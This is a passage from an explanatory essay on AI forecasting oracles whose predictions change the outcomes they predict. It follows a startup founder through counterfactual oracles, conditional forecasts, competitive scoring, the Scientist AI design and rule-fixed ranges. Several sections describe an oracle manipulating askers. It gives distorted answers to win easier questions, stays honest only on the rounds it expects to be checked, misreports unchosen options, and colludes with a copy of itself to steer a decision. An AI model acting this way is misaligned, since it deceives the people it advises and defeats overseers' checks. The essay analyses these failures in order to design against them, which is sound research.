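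The oracle could instead forecast a world in which it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want forecasts and might build another oracle. A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post suggested supposing that nobody could ever read any oracle's forecasts, as if this were a law of nature. People would then have no reason to build a replacement. Although developers can hide one answer at random, they can't create a world without readable forecasts to train the oracle on.

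Rubi and Johannes also consider imagining that the oracle has been replaced with a simple one that always gives the same probabilities. The real oracle would forecast what would happen after people heard those probabilities. This removes the circularity, but the forecast depends on which probabilities the replacement gives. If the replacement always announced 50%, the founder would work and the real oracle would forecast 60%, but if it always announced 20%, she would quit and the forecast would be 5%.

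### The cost of hidden rounds

The drawback of hidden rounds is that the people who asked get no answer. If 1,000 founders consult an oracle each year and it hides one answer in ten, it has only 100 cases a year to learn from and has to wait a year for each result. Hiding more answers would speed up learning but leave more founders without advice.

Medical researchers face the same trade-off when they update models that score patients' risk. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) analyses a scheme in which doctors receive no scores for a chosen group of patients, and researchers retrain the model on that group alone. The group must be large enough to produce an accurate model, but small enough that too many patients don't miss the benefit of a score. The paper acknowledges that withholding scores looks ethically doubtful, but proves that under some simplifying assumptions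 the benefits generally outweigh the harm. It also warns that patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the group without scores. Similarly, data on founders who read "5%" and kept working anyway can't show how founders do without a forecast.

Commenters on *problems with counterfactual oracles*, another LessWrong discussion, debated whether an oracle could learn if hidden rounds were very rare. One worried that it would get a long series of meaningless zero scores for answers people had read, and might learn the wrong lesson from them. Another replied that developers could skip training on the rounds where people had read the answer. They could also train the oracle on past data first, and use hidden rounds only to keep it up to date.

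Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* suggests using hidden rounds even if past data can provide most of the training, because old data become less relevant as the world changes. Old data can also contain patterns that don't hold for new questions. Hidden rounds are drawn from the questions people are asking now, so a model that does well on them should also give good baseline forecasts on the rest.

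Holtman's version shows people every real answer. The oracle first learns a model of the world from its records. It then makes a copy for planning, in which people see a blank screen whatever the oracle answers. It finds the most accurate forecast for that imagined world and displays it in the real one. Since the imagined people never see the answer, the oracle can't make its forecast more accurate by influencing them.

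Every founder can then have an answer, but the oracle must predict how people respond to a blank screen without any record of people seeing one. Holtman suggests using past cases in which people got an answer to a different question that told them nothing about the current one. A founder who asked only about office rents, for example, heard no forecast of her company's success, so what she did next is some evidence of what founders do without one. But founders who ask about rents may be more committed than those who ask whether they will fail. Random hiding avoids this kind of bias, which is the reason to use it even though some founders then get no answer.

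### An oracle that expects people to read its answers

If one answer in ten is hidden, the oracle could infer that people will probably read any given answer. This does no harm if the oracle is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only its score on the current question, because every answer people read scores zero. But Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle that also optimized its scores on later questions could distort an answer to get people to ask it easier questions.

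Commenters on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* mainly disagreed about whether training would produce an oracle like that. One imagined a crude training method that scrambles the model completely after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. A model that survived this for long would probably be one that arranged its own future successes. Ordinary training reduces the loss on the current question, so it should discourage any answer that sacrifices accuracy now for an advantage later. Another commenter replied that models that optimize for more than the current question might still emerge if they were simpler or easier for training to find. Rubi and Johannes think a myopic oracle is more likely, but that nobody can yet guarantee or test for this.

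The random device provides some protection even against an oracle with other aims, because every distorted answer risks a worse score as long as the oracle can't predict which answers the device will hide. An oracle that could predict this might answer honestly on those rounds and manipulate people on the rest, and its record would look perfect. In the founder's case, answering "5%" instead of "60%" adds 0.3025 to the expected loss on a hidden round. If the device hides one answer in ten, the average penalty is about 0.03. If it hides one in a thousand to save money, the penalty is only 0.0003, so a much weaker interest in what happens after she reads the answer could outweigh it.

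## Conditional forecasts, competing predictors and answers given as ranges

Hiding answers leaves some founders without advice, and the forecasts shown to the others may stop being true once they read them. Other remedies let everyone read every answer, and the simplest of these is to ask a different question.

### Asking about each choice separately

The founder asked whether her company would succeed, and took the answer as her chance of success if she worked. She could instead ask for a conditional forecast for each thing she might do. An honest oracle would answer "60% if you work, 5% if you quit". She would then see that working is worth 3 and quitting 0.5, and would work. The single answer "5%" didn't distinguish her from a founder with a real obstacle, who would hear "5% if you work, 5% if you quit" and know that she should quit.

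The question also has to cover what other people do. Suppose the founder's investors read the answer too, and that working gives her a 60% chance of success if they stay and a 15% chance if they leave. "60% if you work" would reassure them and "15% if you work" would scare them off, so the oracle could again give either answer and be right. She needs to ask about her work and the investors' decision together. If she hears "60% if you work and they stay, 15% if you work and they leave", she learns that she should talk to her investors first.

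In Hudson's more everyday example, a professor chooses between restaurants for lunch without specifying what to order at each. A forecast of a disappointing meal could still lead the professor to order something cheap. Describing each action more fully in the question leaves the forecast less room to influence the result, but the number of possible actions grows quickly.

### The forecast that nobody checks

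The founder will either work or quit, so only one of the oracle's two forecasts can be checked. Suppose the oracle's Brier loss is calculated only on the forecast for the choice she makes. If it honestly answers "60% if you work, 5% if you quit", she works and the oracle's expected loss is 0.24. If it answers "30% if you work, 5% if you quit", working no longer seems worthwhile, so she quits and the oracle's expected loss is only 0.0475. The 30% is false, but nobody will find out because she never does the work that would test it.

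This is worse than the original problem in one respect, because the bare "5%" was true once she had heard it. With conditional forecasts, the same preference for certainty rewards the oracle for giving a false answer about the number she most needs.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that the difficulty is general, a result that Hudson set out to overcome. If the asker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can ensure that a single predictor reveals the best action. In their example, the first action leads to a good outcome half the time and the second a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, a predictor that forecasts honestly has an expected loss of 0.69. If it instead gives the first action a 20% chance of a good outcome, the asker takes the second and the predictor's expected loss falls to 0.56.

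A rule that isn't symmetric could reward the oracle for success. Hudson describes a method by Oesterheld and Conitzer in which the expert picks the action and gets a larger reward the better the outcome is for the asker. This finds the best action, but somebody has to specify how much each outcome is worth. It can also fail if the outcome changes what the asker wants or whether she can report it honestly. An oracle rewarded for the company's success also has a stake in events, which its designers presumably hoped to avoid.

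Paying forecasters for improving on the current forecast doesn't solve the problem either, although it removed the bias towards failure when there was only one question. Chen, Kash and colleagues give a hiring example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, but an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore has an incentive to push B's forecast below 70% so that the manager hires A, who the expert believes is less likely to finish on time.

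Chen and colleagues solve this by having the asker take every action with some probability, and dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the founder commits to a random device that makes her follow the better-looking forecast 99 times in 100 and do the opposite once in 100. A loss on the rare choice then counts 100 times over, which exactly makes up for its rarity. The oracle's expected loss is the sum of its expected losses on both forecasts, whichever choice she favours:

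honest: 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875

"30% if you work": 0.24 + (0.3 − 0.6)² + 0.0475 = 0.3775.

The lie now carries a penalty of 0.09 and no benefit. The founder loses little on average, since a 1% chance of abandoning a good company reduces her expected payoff by 0.025. But she would have to actually abandon the company when the device told her to.

Chen and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every action unless every action has some chance of happening. If the founder would never quit, the oracle's expected score can't depend on its beliefs about quitting, so it isn't rewarded for reporting them honestly. Smaller chances require larger payments. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by 1,000, and the worst-case cost to whoever pays the forecasters grows with that multiplier. Hudson adds that people often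 can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and that training a model on very rare choices takes an enormous amount of data.

### Two predictors scored against each other

Hudson's own solution uses two predictors that both give conditional forecasts. Each predictor's score is its own result minus the other's. For each action, the founder uses the more optimistic of the two forecasts. The table shows what happens when both predictors honestly give her a 5% chance if she quits.

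| Predictor A, if she works | Predictor B, if she works | Her choice | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Works | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | Quits | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 30% | 60% | Works | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

If the founder quits, both predictors' losses fall by 0.1925 and the difference between them stays at zero, so neither gains by making her easier to predict. It is also unstable for both to say 30%. If B switches to 60%, the founder believes the more optimistic forecast and works, so B gains 0.09 and A loses the same amount.

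Flattery isn't stable either when a founder believes the more optimistic predictor. Suppose she faces a real obstacle and both predictors tell her she has a 90% chance of success if she works, when the true chance is 5%. If one of them switches to 5%, she still works because the other forecast is still 90%. The honest predictor then outscores the other by (0.9 − 0.05)² = 0.7225.

Hudson proved that if two or more predictors all know the true probabilities, then in any equilibrium the asker takes the action she would have chosen if she had known them too, and the forecasts for that action are honest. In an equilibrium, no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson also proved that any symmetric rule with this property must be zero-sum, like this one, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

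Forecasts for the action she rejects are less reliable. For example, both predictors could put her chance at 25% if she quits. She would then value quitting at 2.5, still less than 3, so she would work and neither predictor would lose anything. If she wants accurate forecasts for several actions, she can choose at random among them. Hudson showed that, under mild conditions, this makes predictors honest about every action she might take. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, it never requires her to risk an action she would find unacceptable.

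The asker can also search a long list of detailed plans with few questions by splitting it in half, asking about the best plan in each half, and repeating with the better half. A thousand plans would need about ten comparisons, and two thousand would need one more. This helps with vague questions like the professor's, because the founder can specify how hard she will work and what her investors will do without asking about every combination.

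The incentive to steer the founder can return if the predictors don't both have the correct probabilities. Suppose A wrongly estimates that she has a 50% chance if she works and a 25% chance if she quits, while B has the correct figures of 60% and 5%. If B reports these figures, she values working at 3, using B's forecast, and quitting at 2.5, using A's. She works, and B leads by 0.01. If B instead reports 50% for working, she values working at only 2 and quits. B then leads by 0.04, because A's error about quitting was larger. Hudson lists this as the main theoretical gap, though it should be less of a concern when both forecasts come from the same model.

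Hudson tested the new training in the simulation where an ordinary network had learned to discourage the actions it forecast inaccurately. In one version, the network competed against a copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from it. Both methods improved accuracy for the chosen action and across all eight actions, and the simulated decision-maker kept benefiting as training continued.

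A further experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the steering signal from training. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further, perhaps because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small artificial world. The decision-maker also gave every action some chance, which by itself helps to keep forecasts honest, although the results changed little when it chose only from the better half of the actions.

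### When predictors cooperate

Scoring forecasters against each other works only if they compete. Forecasters with separate scores can gain by cooperating, as *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020) explains. Under the Brier score and similar rules, forecasters who disagree always do better as a group if they all report their average forecast. For example, if one believes an event has a 40% chance of happening and another believes 80%, they can both report 60%. This lowers their combined loss by 0.08 whether or not the event happens, and the person paying them never learns that they disagreed.

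Two predictors can't gain by colluding under Hudson's rule, because their scores always add up to zero. With three predictors, two could pool their forecasts and gain at the expense of the third. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* mentions competitive scoring rules among those earlier researchers had found vulnerable to collusion.

The more serious danger comes from predictors with goals other than a good score. If both aimed to make the founder quit, they could both forecast "30% if you work". Each would score zero, the same as if both had been honest. Either could gain 0.09 by breaking this agreement, so it would last only as long as neither did. The theorem requires predictors that know the same things, and two copies of one model are the most likely to meet that requirement. They are probably also the most likely to reason alike and keep such an agreement.

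### How the Scientist AI design chooses an answer

The system designed by the Scientist AI programme can answer the founder's original question without being asked about each choice separately. A component called the Predictor estimates probabilities, and ordinary program code around it, called the Scaffold, selects which answer people see.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* prohibits any training signal that rewards a Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. Developers may not choose between versions of the model by their accuracy in use, since a version whose forecasts of failure made founders quit would look more accurate. They may add later outcomes to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. Such a record would need to include the forecast the founder heard, or the new model might learn that companies like hers fail even without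 one. The prohibition doesn't cover customers, who may still buy whichever oracle has the best track record.

The design treats a released answer as an intervention, meaning something set from outside that can change later events but reveals nothing about earlier ones. Suppose one founder in five faces a real obstacle, and earlier forecasters could tell which ones. They told the blocked founders "5%" and the rest "60%". A new Predictor can't tell them apart and has to estimate what would happen if the system released "60%". If it treated that answer as evidence, it would notice that founders who heard "60%" in the past had no obstacle, and would conclude that the chance was 60%. But releasing an answer doesn't remove an obstacle. The founder would work, and her chance would be

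0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49.

Treating the answer as an intervention gives the correct figure. Developers could teach a Predictor to do this by setting up small situations in which forecasts influence events and including the results in its training data.

The Scaffold then searches for self-consistent answers. For this founder they are 5% and 49%, and for the original founder they are 5% and 60%. The suggested auditable criteria for choosing between them include accuracy on past data, how closely an answer meets the self-consistency condition, and a lower predicted probability of harm.

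The original founder's two answers do equally well on the first two criteria, because both come from the same Predictor, with the same record on past data, and both meet the condition exactly. The Scaffold therefore has to choose by the remaining criterion, harm. If harm means that the company fails, its probability is 40% after "60%" and 95% after "5%", so the Scaffold should release "60%". If harm means that the founder spends a year on a company that fails anyway, its probability is 40% after "60%" and zero after "5%", so the Scaffold should release "5%". Either definition would look sensible in an audit, but whoever writes the definition decides whether the founder carries on.

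*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls the definition of harm a very difficult question and leaves it to human designers. Its examples of harm include an AI escaping human oversight and one actor accumulating too much power. A rule written for such disasters probably wouldn't distinguish between the two answers a founder might receive, so the programmers' default would determine the answer.

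One reasonable default would be to let the person who bears the consequences decide. Before hearing any forecast, the founder could ask for whichever correct answer would leave her best off, and the Scaffold would give her "60%". This works less well when the answer affects people who want different things. If a forecast of victory would come true for either of two candidates, somebody has to choose between them. Voters could learn from an audit which rule the Scaffold followed and still disagree with it.

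The Scaffold can also withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with saying nothing. Suppose the designers count a failed company as harm. If the original founder would work without a forecast, her chance of failure is 40%, which is odds of about 0.67. A forecast of "5%" raises her chance of failure to 95%, which is odds of 19. That is more than 28 times as high, so the system should withhold the forecast. A founder with a real obstacle has a 95% chance of failure with or without the forecast, so the system can release it and save her a year's work.

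This test is useful because it separates harmful forecasts of failure from helpful ones. It needs a Predictor that can identify who faces an obstacle, and it assumes that giving no answer is a safe default. The design is still largely a set of requirements, and its mathematical bound on the risk of training a dangerous Predictor depends on premises that the paper supports with informal arguments.

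### Reporting a range fixed by a rule

People consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them, so Heitzig accepts the influence and objects only to the system's freedom to choose among self-consistent answers. The oracle would instead report a set of probabilities, and a rule written in advance would determine exactly which probabilities are in the set.

The example is a startup whose investors also read the forecast. With no forecast, its chance of success is 40%. The self-consistent single answers are 10%, 80% and 90%. With the response function Heitzig chose, announcing 40% lowers the chance to 31%, announcing 31% lowers it to 23%, and further corrections lead down to 10%. As in the bank-run example, the middle value is a dividing line, and repeated corrections move forecasts below 80% to 10% and forecasts above 80% to 90%.

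People may read a range selectively. An optimistic investor might act on the top of it and a nervous one on the bottom. Heitzig therefore requires the set to contain every probability that could result from people adopting some part of it, and no others. People might also ignore the answer, so the set always includes the baseline.

Many sets can meet this condition, and the basic version of the rule picks the smallest. The oracle starts with the baseline of 40% and adds only what the condition requires. If people hear "40%", the chance becomes 31%, so the oracle adds 31%. If they hear "31%", the chance becomes 23%, so it adds that too. If they hear both 31% and 40%, the chance becomes 27%, which it also adds. The additions continue down to 10%. The oracle never adds 80% or 90%, because it started below the dividing line and every reaction kept the chance there. The finished set contains everything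 from 10% to about 26%, with scattered points up to 40%. As a single interval, that is 10% to 40%.

The even-handed version starts with the baseline and all three self-consistent answers, then adds whatever else the condition requires, which gives the whole range from 10% to 90%.

Heitzig assumes that the founder responds to the middle of a range, and that a wide range unsettles her and pulls her chance of success back towards 40%. If she hears "10% to 90%", her chance is about 41%, almost the same as without a forecast. By the same formula, "10% to 40%" would reduce it to about 22%. A plain "90%" would also have been correct, because hearing it would have raised her chance to 90%. A rule that can't favour success over failure can therefore leave her with a much lower chance than another correct answer would have given her.

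Heitzig defends leaving the higher values out of the smallest answer because somebody who starts from the baseline and keeps correcting the forecast will never reach them. That is true of repeated small corrections, but a trusted oracle could reach those values with a single announcement, so it seems wrong to treat 90% as unreachable.

The even-handed answer can be worse for the hearer than the smallest answer. The founder in the running example, who would work if she heard nothing, has a baseline of 60%. If she hears "60%", she works and her chance of success is 60%, so the smallest answer is "60%". The even-handed answer is "5% or 60%". If she treats the two as equally likely, she puts her chance at 32.5% and quits, because that is below her 35% threshold. For the hesitant founder, whose baseline is 32.5%, the smallest answer is "5% or 32.5%", and she quits whichever number she believes.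 The smallest answer thus tends to reinforce the confidence or doubt people already had.

When the oracle answers with a range, the decision also depends heavily on the listener's temperament. If the founder in the running example heard "10% to 90%" and planned for the worst, she would value working at −2 and quit. If she planned for the best, she would value it at 6 and keep working. Neither choice would be a mistake, since the oracle gave her no reason to prefer one end of the range.

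Heitzig proved that the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent value that repeated corrections would reach, provided two conditions hold. People's response must rise without jumps as the forecast rises, and a range must never provoke a stronger reaction than the individual values in it would. The startup case breaks the second condition because ambiguity has an effect of its own, so the exact set has gaps.

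The theorem makes the answer easy to compute, but the answer can depend heavily on the baseline. If the startup's founder had no such reaction to ambiguity, a baseline of 79% would give an answer of 10% to 79%, while a baseline of 81% would give 81% to 90%. An error of two percentage points in estimating what happens without a forecast could therefore turn a very discouraging answer into an excellent one.

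Somebody still has to choose between the smallest and the even-handed rule, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. Making that choice once is less worrying than choosing separately for each question, because whoever makes it doesn't know which founders it will help. Heitzig also offers the rule as a way for the Scientist AI's Scaffold to choose between self-consistent answers. The rule wouldn't fit directly, since it produces a set and the Scaffold releases one answer.

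The oracle must also know how people would react to answers it never gives, but only the answer it releases can be checked against an outcome. If it wrongly believed that announcing 90% would lead to a 70% chance, it would reject 90% as not self-consistent, and nobody would discover the error. Heitzig lists this as an open question. The founder faced the same difficulty when the oracle misreported her chance of success if she worked, and so does the Scientist AI design. In both designs, a mistaken Predictor has no incentive to keep the error, but it may lack the data to correct it.

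### What each remedy offers a founder

The table compares the remedies for a founder who has to decide whether to keep working.

| Remedy | Honesty | What she learns | Who chooses the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts from one predictor | It can gain by lying about the choice she rejects | What her work can achieve, if the forecasts are honest | She does, but the predictor can steer her |
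| Hudson's joint scoring | Honest about the best choice, if both predictors know the truth and don't collude | Which choice is best, and her chance if she makes it | She does |
| Scientist AI | No reward for lying, if the training works as planned | One forecast that allows for her reaction | Whoever writes the Scaffold's criteria |
| Heitzig's smallest answer | The rule leaves no choice of answer, but needs accurate estimates of reactions | Where things are heading from the baseline | Mostly the baseline, through a rule set in advance |
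| Heitzig's even-handed answer | As above | All the self-consistent possibilities | Mostly her own reading of the range |

Conditional forecasts are the most useful kind for the founder because she can see from them what her own work would change. Joint scoring can make them trustworthy, so she would do best with both. Developers could also train the predictors under the Scientist AI's rule against rewarding them for the consequences of their forecasts, which would make them less likely to develop goals other than a good score.

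This combination is less help to a depositor in a bank run. "The bank will survive if most people leave their money in" may be honest, but no single depositor can choose what most people do. Each still has to guess how the others will react, and would probably ask the oracle for a plain forecast of whether the bank will fail. If both a calm answer and an alarming one would come true, the oracle has to release one of them, give a range that may alarm people anyway, or say nothing. The choice of rule matters far more here than for a founder who can act on her own.
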